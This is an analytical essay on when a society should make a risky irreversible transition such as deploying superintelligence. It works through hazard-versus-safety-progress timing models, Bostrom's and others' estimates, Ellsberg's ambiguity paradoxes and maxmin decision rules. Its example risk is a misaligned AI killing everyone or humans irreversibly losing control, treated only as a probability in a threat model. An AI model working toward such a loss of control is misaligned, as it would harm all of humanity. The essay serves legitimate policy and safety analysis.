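# Choosing when to make a risky technological transition when the key probabilities are unknown

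## What is the timing decision, and which quantities are unknown?

A risky technological transition is a society's one-off, irreversible step into a new technological state. The step either succeeds or ends in catastrophe, and the society must decide whether to take it now or wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make the step safer, but it also leaves the society exposed to other dangers that might destroy it, including some that the new technology could have removed. Several authors have built small models in which these two effects balance at some best date. The models need only a few inputs, but nobody knows their values with any precision.

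The usual example is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Suppose a society can already build such a system. If the system is aligned, so that it pursues the aims its builders intended, it could help prevent wars, counter engineered diseases and avoid other threats, but if it is misaligned, it could kill everyone. The society can deploy it this year, in ten years or in a hundred. Other technologies pose a similar choice. For example, a geoengineering project might permanently end much of the danger from climate change, but it might also cause a disaster if engineers botch it.

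When to make the transition depends on two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition and grows with time. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an asteroid collision, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 unless someone can deflect the asteroid. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from the transition out of that condition, and its size generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes. State risk is a reason to make the transition early, but whether step risk favors delay depends on whether waiting makes the transition safer.

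A society that stops advancing still faces danger from any risky technology it already has. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that much of the literature on growth and catastrophe assumes stagnation is perfectly safe. AI development has the same feature on a smaller scale. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of slowing down AI, separates the danger of having a given model in use, which accumulates each month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which accumulates with each gain in capability. A pause stops the danger from new training while it lasts, but the models already in use remain dangerous. Slowing down without learning anything therefore prolongs exposure to existing models without making the advance itself safer.

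### The basic model

Three numbers describe the simplest version of the decision. The background hazard, h, is the yearly chance, while society waits, of a catastrophe that permanently prevents the transition. The starting risk, p0, is the probability that a transition made today ends in catastrophe. Safety progress, k, is the yearly proportional rate at which waiting lowers the transition risk.

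Under a constant hazard h, the chance of surviving T years is exp(−hT), where exp is the exponential function. In Gan's example, a monthly hazard of 0.01 adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The transition risk also falls exponentially, to p0 exp(−kT) after T years of safety work. It halves about every three and a half years if k is 0.2, and about every 35 years if k is 0.02.

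Society has to survive the wait and then survive the crossing. The success probability for a transition at date T is therefore the product of the two chances:

V(T) = exp(−hT) × (1 − p0 exp(−kT))

To find the best date, write p for the transition risk as it stands at some moment and consider waiting slightly longer. The background hazard may strike during that time, and if it does, it destroys a prospect that would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. The loss from waiting is thus h(1 − p) per year. Meanwhile safety work lowers the transition risk by kp per year. Waiting pays as long as kp is larger than h(1 − p), and a line of algebra turns this into the condition that p is larger than h/(h + k). Call that fraction the acceptable risk. Society should wait until the transition risk has fallen to it and then cross. Setting p0 exp(−kT) equal to h/(h + k) and solving for T gives the date:

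T* = (1/k) × ln(p0 (h + k)/h)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A negative result means the starting risk is already below the acceptable level, so the best date is today.

When the starting risk is one half, waiting has value only if k is larger than h, so a society whose safety research improves more slowly than its other dangers accumulate should cross at once, even at those odds. As long as h stays constant and positive, crossing eventually is always better than never crossing, because a society that waits forever is certain to meet the background catastrophe. The formula also relies on smooth progress. If safety research came in bursts, a period when waiting isn't worthwhile could come before one when it is very worthwhile, and a planner who crossed as soon as delay stopped helping would cross too soon.

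*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) credits a minimal version of this trade-off to Binder, who in 2021 weighed accumulated background risk against the one-off risk of deploying superintelligence. In Binder's numerical example, the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the transition risk falls by 10 percent a year (k ≈ 0.105), so the acceptable risk is just under 1 percent. Binder also noted that a single government may fear for its own survival more than for humanity's and so use a larger h. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, its acceptable risk is about 9 percent. A new safety technique could then lower the transition risk below the government's threshold while it was still well above humanity's, leading the government to deploy superintelligence when humanity should have waited.

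### Counting the years before the transition

So far only success has counted, and the years spent waiting have had no value of their own. That is a fair simplification if what follows a successful transition dwarfs everything before it. To relax it, let s be the value of one year of life before the transition and B the total value of what follows a successful one. Each further year of waiting now earns s. The loss from the background hazard becomes hB(1 − p) and the gain from safety work becomes kBp, so waiting pays while s + kBp is larger than hB(1 − p). The acceptable risk falls to:

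(h − s/B)/(h + k)

Suppose that the hazard is 0.001 and that the world after the transition is worth 2,000 years of present life. The acceptable risk is then half of what it was, so society should wait for the transition risk to halve once more, which takes another 35 years if k is 0.02 and another 3.5 years if k is 0.2. A hazard of h leaves 1/h further years on average, each worth s, so never making the transition is worth s/h. When B is smaller than s/h, the acceptable risk is negative and it is best never to make the transition, even if it is perfectly safe. At a hazard of 0.001, a transition has to offer more than 1,000 years' worth of present life to be worth considering.

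In his paper, Bostrom assigns values to these symbols from a person-affecting stance, which counts only the interests of people alive now. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery, who might do well to wait for a better surgeon but may die of the disease first. The hazard here is ordinary mortality. Existing people have about 40 years left on average, so h is 1/40, or 0.025 a year. Bostrom assumes that aligned superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The unit of value is one year of life, so s is 1 and B is 1,400.

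With those inputs, launching at once gives people more expected life than never launching if the probability of catastrophe is below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to each life, the threshold would be 33 percent. When launch can be delayed, waiting is sometimes better than launching at once. For a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, which leaves a risk of about 19 percent at launch. A 3 percent discount on future years lengthens the best wait to 11.3 years, but if life after the transition is also twice as good as life now, it drops to 6.7 years. The best wait is short when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. With the same 50 percent starting risk and no discounting, progress of 1 percent a year is too slow to justify any wait, while at 90 percent a year the best wait is 1.7 years, after which little risk remains.

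Bostrom leaves aside the impersonal perspective, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist depending on the choice. In a note at the head of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he defers that analysis to future work and warns that it might never get done. Leaving it out greatly affects the date. If we keep the 50 percent starting risk and 10 percent yearly progress but replace ordinary mortality with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of losing humanity's whole future, the basic formula gives a wait of about 38 years instead of 9.4.

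Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom denies that his models support any particular policy, and he often finds a pause worthwhile late in development, once researchers can study the actual system. His arithmetic follows from his premises, but it seems doubtful that a sum of life-years captures even what living people want, since many of them would also like humanity to continue after they die.

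### Four test worlds

Every input to the formula is disputed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a starting risk of 15 percent and cites surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38 to 51 percent put the chance of an extreme disaster at 10 percent or more. In a worked example that Gan reuses, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI during an 18-month development sprint. These estimates do not all concern the same event, but differences in definition hardly explain such a wide gap.

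The rate of safety progress is even harder to estimate. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, so modellers have to infer it from expert judgement. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), varying just the judgement about what a pause would achieve moves the fitted productivity of safety research from 0.060 to 0.117 per month.

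The background hazard h depends partly on which other inventions are on the way. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) holds that the strongest argument for hastening superintelligence is that an aligned system could help with other dangerous transitions, but concedes that losing time for alignment work might cancel or outweigh this benefit. An alternative is to slow the dangerous inventions and speed up the protective ones. Policy can therefore affect h, although the basic model treats it as fixed.

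Four combinations of high and low values, all with a starting risk of one half, are enough to show how the answers differ. An annual hazard of 0.001 gives society about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, and a hazard of 0.01 gives it about 37 percent. The values are round numbers chosen for illustration, and choosing a defensible range for them is a separate problem.

| Test world | h | k | Acceptable risk | Best date (years from now) | Success probability at that date |
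|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1: low hazard, slow progress | 0.001 | 0.02 | 4.8% | 118 | 0.85 |
| World 2: low hazard, fast progress | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.5% | 23 | 0.97 |
| World 3: high hazard, slow progress | 0.01 | 0.02 | 33% | 20 | 0.54 |
| World 4: high hazard, fast progress | 0.01 | 0.2 | 4.8% | 12 | 0.85 |

Crossing today succeeds with probability 0.5 in every row, so the amount by which the last column exceeds 0.5 is the gain from waiting until the best date. In World 3, waiting twenty years raises the chance of success by only four percentage points, because the background hazard cancels most of the gain from safety research. Worlds 1 and 4 have the same acceptable risk and the same chance of success, although their best dates are more than a century apart. Both quantities depend only on the ratio of h to k, and World 4 is World 1 with everything happening ten times as fast. Worlds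 2 and 3 have nearly the same best date but very different chances of success. A planner could therefore be right about the best date and badly wrong about the chance of success, or the reverse.

Decision theorists distinguish between risk and ambiguity. Under *risk*, the decision maker knows the probabilities but not the outcome. For example, a planner who knew from the table that she lived in World 2 would wait 23 years and accept a 3 percent chance of failure. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which probabilities are right. A planner who knows only that one of the four rows is true can still compute how well any date would turn out in each world, but she lacks well-founded weights for combining the results.

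RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the broader term *deep uncertainty* for cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. In the timing decision, that would mean doubting that transition risk declines exponentially at all, or disagreeing about whether B should include people who do not yet exist.

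## Why does the expected-value date move so much, and is averaging over the uncertainty enough?

The best date ranges from 12 to 118 years across the four test worlds. The spread is so wide because the factor 1/k in the formula for T* sets the timescale, so slow safety progress magnifies the effect of a mistake about the background hazard. Lowering the estimated hazard from 0.01 to 0.001 moves the best date from 12 years to 23 if safety progress is fast, but from 20 years to 118 if it is slow.

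The wait is longest at intermediate rates of progress, where research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to finish soon. With a starting risk of one half, the longest wait is about 0.23/h years and occurs when k is about 3.3 times h. That is 23 years at a hazard of 0.01 and 232 years at 0.001, so the date can move further than the four test worlds show.

Bostrom's results show the same pattern, except for one entry in his table that looks like a misprint. For a starting risk of 95 percent, the table gives 16.9 years at progress of 0.1 percent a year, 14.3 years at 1 percent and 15.5 years at 10 percent. The middle figure should be the highest, and his formula gives about 31 years for it.

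Changes in values can move the date as much as changes in the facts. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 0.1 percent of its current level each year, the best policy is to launch at once. With a 3 percent discount on future years, the best policy is to wait 142 years. If life after the transition is also twice as good as life now, the best policy is again to launch at once. Discounting causes the long wait because it shrinks the value of a very long life, which lowers the acceptable risk to about 43 percent. The risk falls so slowly that it takes 142 years to drop those seven points.

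### Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion

In the basic model, a planner's attitude to risk has no effect on the date. The only outcomes are success and catastrophe, so anyone who prefers success will choose the date that makes it most likely. Risk aversion matters once there is an outcome between the two, such as a safe but poorer life without the technology.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner who decides on everyone's behalf whether to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year and there is no risk of extinction. With it, consumption might grow by 30 percent a year, but a misaligned system might kill everyone immediately. They calculate the probability of extinction from AI, or p(doom), at which the planner would be indifferent between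 the two options.

The answer depends mostly on a number θ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If C is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, its value to the planner is:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

Death has a value of zero. At θ = 1 the formula becomes ln(C), so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value, and value has no upper limit. For any θ above 1, the value cannot exceed 1/(θ − 1). A planner with a high θ therefore thinks present consumption already provides most of the value that consumption can provide, and she will risk very little for more.

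The middle column below gives the tolerable risk that Growiec and Prettner report for a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth. (Their text misprints the figure for θ = 1.5 as 0.0028 percent.)

| θ | Tolerable chance of immediate extinction | The same, if present consumption is 50 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
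| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1% |

The tolerable risk falls by a factor of about 40,000 between θ = 1 and θ = 2, though both values lie within the range that Growiec and Prettner take from empirical work. This drop may be exaggerated, because their figures imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, which looks more like an annual income in dollars than a ratio. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with a multiple of 50. Risk aversion still matters a great deal, but at θ = 1.5 the planner would accept a 9 percent chance of extinction instead of about 0.25 percent.

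Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1 because most estimates for individuals are in that range. They warn that these estimates describe how people spread consumption over their lives, and may be of little use for deciding how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Bostrom applies a similar formula to years of life, with a much lower coefficient of 0.26. For a 50 percent starting risk and 10 percent yearly progress, adding this risk aversion lengthens the best wait in his model only from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

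A risk-averse person dislikes gambles even when she knows the odds, whereas an ambiguity-averse person dislikes not knowing the odds and would give something up to have a gamble with the same prizes and known odds. In all four test worlds, crossing today succeeds with probability 0.5. Crossing after 118 years succeeds with a probability between 0.29 and 0.89, depending on the world, with an average of 0.58. A planner who weights the worlds equally and maximises expected value would therefore wait 118 years rather than cross today. An ambiguity-averse planner might prefer the known 0.5, whatever her attitude to risk.

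### Averaging over the unknowns

A Bayesian represents all her uncertainty with probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in, so she would say that the timing decision needs no special rule. She treats the hazard and the rate of safety progress like any other unknowns and gives each pair of values a prior probability, meaning its probability before any further evidence. For each date, she averages V(T) over all the pairs, weighted by these probabilities, and she picks the date with the highest average. Since success and catastrophe are the only outcomes, this average is her overall probability of success. She sees no reason to care whether a probability of 0.6 came from known odds or from an average over several theories.

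With equal weights on the four test worlds, the best date is about 20 years from now, and the average chance of success is 0.74. At that point, waiting another year would add about 0.6 percentage points to the chance of success in World 1, subtract about 0.7 in World 4, and hardly change it in the other two. Every date between 12 and 37 years from now has an average within two percentage points of the best, so the exact date matters little to the average. But the chance of success differs greatly between the worlds. If World 1 is the real one, crossing after 20 years succeeds with probability 0.65, while a longer wait could raise that to 0.85.

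If one takes the shortcut of putting average values of h and k into the formula for T*, the result depends on which average one uses.

| Method | Date (years from now) | Average success probability over the four worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Average the success probabilities, then choose the date | 20 | 0.74 |
| Insert arithmetic means (h = 0.0055, k = 0.11) | 21 | 0.74 |
| Insert geometric means (h = 0.0032, k = 0.063) | 37 | 0.73 |
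| Average the four best dates | 43 | 0.72 |

Using geometric means, the natural choice for quantities known only to within a factor of ten, nearly doubles the wait here. The arithmetic means come close to the right date, but by luck. A planner who used either pair of means would also overestimate her chance of success, expecting a probability of 0.85 when her true average is at most 0.74.

The shortcuts fail because V(T) is curved in h and k, and the average of two exponential curves isn't the exponential curve for the average rate. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.01 per year. Society then has about a 31 percent chance of lasting 500 years, nearly all of it from the case where the hazard is low. At a constant hazard of 0.0055, the chance would be 6 percent. Similarly, most of the average transition risk remaining after 20 years comes from the cases where progress is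 slow, because fast progress would have left little of it.

Economists know this effect from discounting. Weisbach (2015), in his *Introduction* to a journal issue on legal decisions under deep uncertainty, considers a benefit of $100 million that arrives in 200 years, when the right discount rate might be 2 or 6 percent. Averaging the two present values gives just under $1 million, which corresponds to a discount rate of 2.35 percent. At the average rate of 4 percent, the present value would be only about $40,000.

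The starting risk p0 is an exception because V(T) is linear in p0. As long as p0 is independent of h and k, replacing its distribution with its mean doesn't change the expected value of V(T). In one of his later models, Bostrom gives equal weight to seven risk levels between 1 and 99 percent, whose mean is exactly 50 percent. In the basic model, a planner with that prior would make the transition on the same date as one who knew the risk was 50 percent.

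### Does rationality require a single prior?

The Bayesian procedure assumes that a rational planner has one prior. The best-known challenge to that assumption is a set of bets that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black balls. A second contains 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. You win $10 if you draw a black ball, and you may choose the urn. Many people choose the first. When the $10 is for a red ball instead, many of the same people choose the first urn again. No single prior fits both choices, because it would have to give black and red each less than an even chance in the second urn.

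Ellsberg's other example uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are yellow, and the other 60 are red or black in unknown proportions. The payoffs are:

| Bet | Yellow | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg expected people to prefer A to B, because A has a known one-in-three chance of winning, and to prefer D to C, because D has a known two-in-three chance. Together these preferences violate the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility theory in 1954. Under this principle, an event in which two options pay the same should not affect the choice between them. A and B pay the same if the ball is black, and so do C and D. Without the black column, the choice between C and D is the same as the choice between A and B.

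Ellsberg defended the choices as reasonable. If they were mistakes, people should want to correct them once someone points out the inconsistency, but he reported that many thoughtful people, including Savage himself, kept their choices.

Later experiments often repeated his result, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. Weisbach summarises a review by Stefan Trautmann, who found that the effect depends heavily on how experimenters ask the question. When the same subjects faced two versions of the experiment, only about 12 percent were ambiguity averse and more than 60 percent chose almost at random. The aversion disappeared when subjects had no reason to fear others' judgment, and some people sought ambiguity when they faced losses or unlikely events. Even people who are ambiguity averse might want a government agency to follow stricter rules when it acts for them.

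The case for relaxing Savage's axiom therefore has to rest on argument. Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler gave one in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009). The axioms guarantee that a person's choices are consistent with each other, but a rational belief also needs some justification. When the evidence is too thin to justify any particular prior, they argue, it is more rational to admit this than to pick one and act as though it were justified. A planner who cannot say why she gives World 1 a quarter of the weight gains little by reasoning consistently from that number. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys the theories that replace the single prior. One of the simplest, maxmin, judges each option by its lowest expected value over a set of priors.

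Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) reject this line of thought in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. They argue that anyone who treats Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists consider absurd, such as avoiding information or letting sunk costs affect a decision. They also object that these theories give no useful account of how to update their "beliefs". They think Ellsberg's choices come from a wariness that makes sense in everyday life, where someone who offers you a bet on unknown odds may have rigged it. People stay wary in the laboratory, even though nobody has rigged the bets there.

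Al-Najjar has a further explanation, which Weisbach also describes. Suppose people treat the bet as two draws from the same urn, with the first ball put back and $10 won for each black ball. With the known urn, they win $0, $10 or $20 with probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter. With the unknown urn, if every mixture is equally likely, each prize has a probability of one third. The average prize is $10 in both cases, but the prizes are more spread out with the unknown urn, so an ordinary risk-averse Bayesian would choose the known one.

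These explanations weaken the argument from Ellsberg's experiments and give a planner little reason to be ambiguity averse about a transition. A society makes the transition only once, so there is no equivalent of the second draw. Some of the people who estimate the risk stand to gain from an early launch, so society has reason to be suspicious, but a Bayesian can allow for that by giving their estimates less weight.

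In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2009), his reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Marciano Siniscalchi argues that the behaviour they find absurd reflects trade-offs that arise naturally for anyone who faces ambiguity over time. That disagreement is about plans with several stages. The two sides are closer on where beliefs come from than their rhetoric suggests. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one. This matters here because a planner who accepts all of Savage's axioms still needs a prior before she can choose a date.

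### Where would the prior come from?

We can't estimate the risk of a transition to superintelligence the way an insurer estimates the risk of a house fire, because there are no past cases to use. The background hazard is a little easier to study, but its worst components, such as engineered pandemics, are also new. Binder, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, calls any numerical estimate of how much risk it is best to accept "necessarily very speculative".

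When evidence is lacking, the result of treating all the possibilities as equally likely depends on how they are described. Suppose a planner knows only that the hazard lies between 0.001 and 0.01 a year. If she spreads her probability evenly over that range, her median hazard is 0.0055. She could equally describe the same range as an average time until catastrophe of between 100 and 1,000 years. If she spreads her probability evenly over those times, her median is 550 years, which corresponds to a hazard of 0.0018. The first median hazard is three times the second, although her evidence is the same.

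Informed people disagree too. Published models use starting risks as far apart as 15 and 75 percent, and Growiec and Prettner list forecasts for the arrival of transformative AI that range from 2027 to 2047. A planner could average the experts' opinions, but she would then have to decide how much weight to give each one.

The date depends heavily on the weights. A planner who gives World 1 a weight of 70 percent and each of the others 10 percent should wait about 75 years. If she gives the 70 percent to World 4 instead, she should wait about 13 years. Neither prior is obviously unreasonable. The equal-weight date of 20 years is not a safe compromise either, because under the prior that favours World 1, crossing then rather than after about 75 years lowers the chance of success from 0.76 to 0.69.

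A Bayesian can fairly answer that society has to act on some date, and that refusing to state a prior doesn't make the decision less of a gamble. Rules that use a set of priors also require judgement, because somebody has to decide what belongs in the set. William Brock and Steven Durlauf, whose work Weisbach summarises, accept Savage's axiom and reject the worst-case rules, but they doubt that averaging helps when there are no data for weighting the models. They want analysts to show decision makers the whole spread of outcomes for each policy, counting every model equally. In the test worlds, a plot of that spread for a 20-year wait would have four bars, at success probabilities of 0.54, 0.65, 0.81 and 0.97.

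## Does planning for the worst case mean waiting longer or going sooner?

A planner who declines to weight the four worlds could judge the 20-year wait by the shortest of those four bars. The maxmin rule does this for every date. It ranks each option by its lowest expected value over an *ambiguity set*, the models that the decision maker won't rule out, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. The rule can favor going sooner as well as waiting longer, although people often take caution to mean a long delay. A catastrophe during the wait counts as much as one at the crossing, so the choice depends on which of these two risks the planner is unsure about.

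Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule its standard form, and a journal version followed in 1989. An option f leads to some outcome in each possible state of the world, u(f) is the utility of that outcome, and C is a set of probability distributions over the states. The value of the option is:

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

Here E_P is the expected value if the distribution P is right. When C contains only one distribution, the formula is ordinary expected utility.

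The rule explains why people prefer the known urn in Ellsberg's two-urn problem. Suppose a person thinks that between 40 and 60 of the 100 balls in the unknown urn are black, and that she values money in proportion to its amount. The lowest expected value of a $10 bet on black from that urn is $4, which occurs if 40 balls are black. A bet on red has the same lowest value, which occurs if 60 are black. Either bet on the known urn, which has 50 balls of each colour, is worth $5, so she prefers that urn for both colours.

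In the timing decision, the states are the test worlds. If a planner refuses to weight them, her set C contains every possible way of dividing the probability among them. An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so the minimum for each date is the chance of success in the world where that chance is lowest.

### The two distinctive axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the formula from conditions on a person's preferences. Most of these are familiar from expected utility theory. For example, she can rank any two options, her rankings are transitive, and she never prefers an option that is worse in every state. The independence axiom is what differs. Suppose she prefers f to g, and a lottery with known odds will decide whether she gets the option she chose or some third option. The standard axiom requires that she still prefer f, whatever the third option is.

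Certainty independence imposes this requirement only when the third option is equally good in every state. For example, a vote might have a known 10 percent chance of banning the transition forever, whichever test world is real. That multiplies every success probability by 0.9, so a planner who preferred waiting 20 years to waiting 60 should still prefer it. The full axiom applies the requirement to every third option, and Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this leaves out hedging. If the third option does well in exactly the worlds where g does badly, mixing it with g removes some of the ambiguity, which could be a good reason for the planner to change her mind.

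Under the axiom of uncertainty aversion, a person who is indifferent between two options must find hedging between them, through any mixture of the two, at least as good as choosing either. In Ellsberg's unknown urn, she is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. If she tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, her chance of winning is one half, however many black balls there are. Standard independence implies that the coin toss adds nothing, but an ambiguity-averse person would value it.

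Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences satisfy their axioms exactly when she behaves as if she were applying the formula with some utility function and some closed, convex set C. They also connect the formula to Abraham Wald's older rule for statistical decisions. Wald thought it was reasonable to minimise the worst expected loss when the experimenter had no prior. The theorem is of little use to someone who rejects uncertainty aversion, as people who seek ambiguity appear to do.

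### Finding the worst case

For any date T after today, a higher hazard h lowers the chance of surviving until then, and slower safety progress (a lower k) leaves more transition risk when the date arrives. V(T) therefore decreases in h and increases in k. If the ambiguity set contains every pairing of their possible values, the highest h with the lowest k is the worst case at every positive date. The maxmin planner then only needs to put that pair into the formula for T*.

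Among the test worlds, that pair is World 3, with a hazard of 0.01 and progress of 0.02. The maxmin date is therefore 20 years, when the transition risk in World 3 is still 33 percent. Waiting until then guarantees a chance of success of at least 0.54, and no other date guarantees more. A Bayesian who weights the four worlds equally also waits about 20 years, but the match is a coincidence, because her date depends on the weights and the maxmin date doesn't.

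This result depends on the hazard and the speed of safety progress being independent. Suppose instead that rapid technical change creates new dangers and new safety methods together, so that only World 1 (low hazard, slow progress) and World 4 (high hazard, fast progress) are possible. World 1 is worse for short waits, because little safety work has been done, and World 4 is worse for long waits, because there has been more time for a disaster to occur. At about 33 years, the chance of success is 0.72 in both worlds. Any other wait lowers the chance in one of them, so the maxmin planner waits about 33 years, even though the best wait is 118 years in World 1 and 12 years in World 4.

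Economists face the same question in *optimal stopping* problems, where someone watches a changing situation and decides when to act irreversibly. *Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors* (Riedel, 2009) uses a minimax theorem to connect worst-case stopping with the classical problem, which has only one prior. When the payoff always moves in the same direction as the underlying quantity, the worst prior is easy to find. In more complex problems, the worst-case beliefs change over time. In an example from *Optimal decision under ambiguity for diffusion processes* (Christensen, 2018), the payoff is the distance of a randomly moving quantity from zero, so the worst case is a downward trend while the quantity is positive and an upward trend while it is negative.

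### One unknown at a time

The 20-year date combines effects that lengthen the wait with effects that shorten it. Applying maxmin with the planner unsure of one quantity at a time separates them. The baseline is the central case, where h and k are at their geometric means (h = 0.0032 and k = 0.063), the starting risk is one half, and the best wait is 37 years.

| What is ambiguous | Worst value | Acceptable risk | Maxmin date (years from now) | Lowest success probability at that date |
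|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 4.8% | 37 | 0.85 |
| Hazard, 0.001 to 0.01 | h = 0.01 | 14% | 21 | 0.70 |
| Safety progress, 0.02 to 0.2 | k = 0.02 | 14% | 65 | 0.70 |
| Hazard and progress | h = 0.01, k = 0.02 | 33% | 20 | 0.54 |
| Starting risk, 0.1 to 0.9 | p0 = 0.9 | 4.8% | 46 | 0.82 |
| All three | all of the above | 33% | 50 | 0.41 |

Ambiguity about the hazard nearly halves the wait. The planner assumes that each year of delay does more harm than in the central case, so she goes ahead at a higher transition risk. Bostrom makes a similar argument about AI systems that are close to superintelligence. Such systems might help people build new bioweapons or destabilise international politics. Large reductions in mortality would probably come more slowly, because new treatments need long clinical trials. He thinks a sudden change in mortality at that stage would more likely be an increase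 than a decrease, and counts this as a further reason to keep any pause short.

Ambiguity about the starting risk, p0, lengthens the wait. The acceptable risk doesn't depend on p0, so a maxmin planner, who assumes the worst case of 0.9 instead of 0.5, has to wait longer for the risk to fall to that level. The extra time is (1/k) × ln(0.9/0.5), or about nine years. A Bayesian whose prior for p0 covers the same range with a mean of 0.5 would still wait 37 years, because she lets the possibility of a low starting risk offset that of a high one.

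Adding ambiguity about progress to ambiguity about the hazard only shortens the wait from 21 years to 20. At a hazard of 0.01, progress rates of k = 0.02 and k = 0.063 lead to similar waits because they lie on either side of the rate that gives the longest one. But when the starting risk is also ambiguous, the wait rises to 50 years. At k = 0.02, it takes 29 years of safety work to reduce a risk of 90 percent to 50 percent.

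Both sides of a debate about timing can therefore appeal to the worst case. One side can be pessimistic about p0, the danger of the transition, and the other about h, the danger the world already faces. Each argument is sound if only that one quantity is unknown. When both are unknown, the planner has to work out their combined effect, and whether it favors waiting or going sooner depends on the range of values each could take.

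### When waiting might not help

Pessimism about safety progress doesn't always lengthen the wait. The table below keeps the hazard and the starting risk at their central values and lowers the slowest rate of progress the planner considers possible.

| Slowest possible k | Maxmin date (years from now) |
|---|---|
| 0.063 | 37 |
| 0.02 | 65 |
| 0.01 | 73 |
| 0.005 | 51 |
| 0.004 | 31 |
| 0.003 or less | 0 |

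The wait is again longest at an intermediate rate, about 0.01, and is zero when k is at or below h. If the planner thinks k may be zero, she must cross today, however unlikely she thinks that is, because maxmin doesn't weight the possibilities in the set by their likelihood. The same holds if waiting could make the transition more dangerous. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause might do more harm than good.

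This recommendation is hard to defend as caution. If two planners agree that safety research probably works well, the one who puts the slowest possible rate at 0.01 could wait 73 years, while the one who puts it at 0.003 could go immediately. The second planner would accept an even chance of catastrophe today because decades of research are worthless in just one model. The recommendation also assumes that the years before the transition have no value.

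### Doubts about what follows a success

Suppose the planner is unsure how good life after the transition would be. If each year before the transition is worth s and what follows a successful one is worth B, as before, the best date becomes:

T* = (1/k) × ln(p0 (h + k)/(h − s/B))

A lower B makes every plan that includes a crossing less valuable, so the worst case is the lowest B in the set. It reduces the acceptable risk and lengthens the wait. For the central values of h, k and p0, the results are:

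| Lowest value of B, in years of present life | Maxmin date (years from now) |
|---|---|
| no limit | 37 |
| 10,000 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 43 |
| 500 | 53 |
| 400 | 62 |
| 320 | 107 |
| 316 or less | never |

Raising B from 10,000 years to infinity shortens the wait by less than a year, while lowering it from 400 to 320 years adds 45 years. Bostrom finds that the effect also levels off in his own model when the benefit is large. Once the world after the transition is much better than the present one, the years before it hardly matter, and the best date depends on the balance between the hazard and safety progress. His waits would be about the same whether that world were modestly better than the present or a thousand times better. A planner who fears that the transition might bring only a small benefit has much more reason to wait.

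Counting the years before the transition also changes the case where progress may be zero. If it is zero, waiting has no effect on the transition risk, so the choice is between crossing today and never crossing. Crossing today is worth B(1 − p0), and never crossing is worth s/h. At the central hazard and a starting risk of one half, the planner should cross today if B is more than about 632 years of present life, and otherwise never cross. A planner who fears that safety work achieves nothing could therefore favor either an immediate launch or a permanent ban. Similarly, in Bostrom's model, the best policy is never to launch when the starting risk is extreme and safety progress is negligible.

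### What economists have found about stopping under ambiguity

In a standard model of job search, an unemployed worker receives one wage offer at a time and accepts the first one above her reservation wage, the lowest wage she would take rather than keep searching. Nishimura and Ozaki (2001), in *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty*, show that greater risk and greater ambiguity (also called Knightian uncertainty) have opposite effects on this wage. If wages become more spread out around the same average, the reservation wage rises, because she can accept the better high offers and refuse the worse low ones. If she becomes less confident about the distribution of wages, the reservation wage falls, because she knows what her current offer pays, while ambiguity only makes further search look worse. She therefore stops searching sooner.

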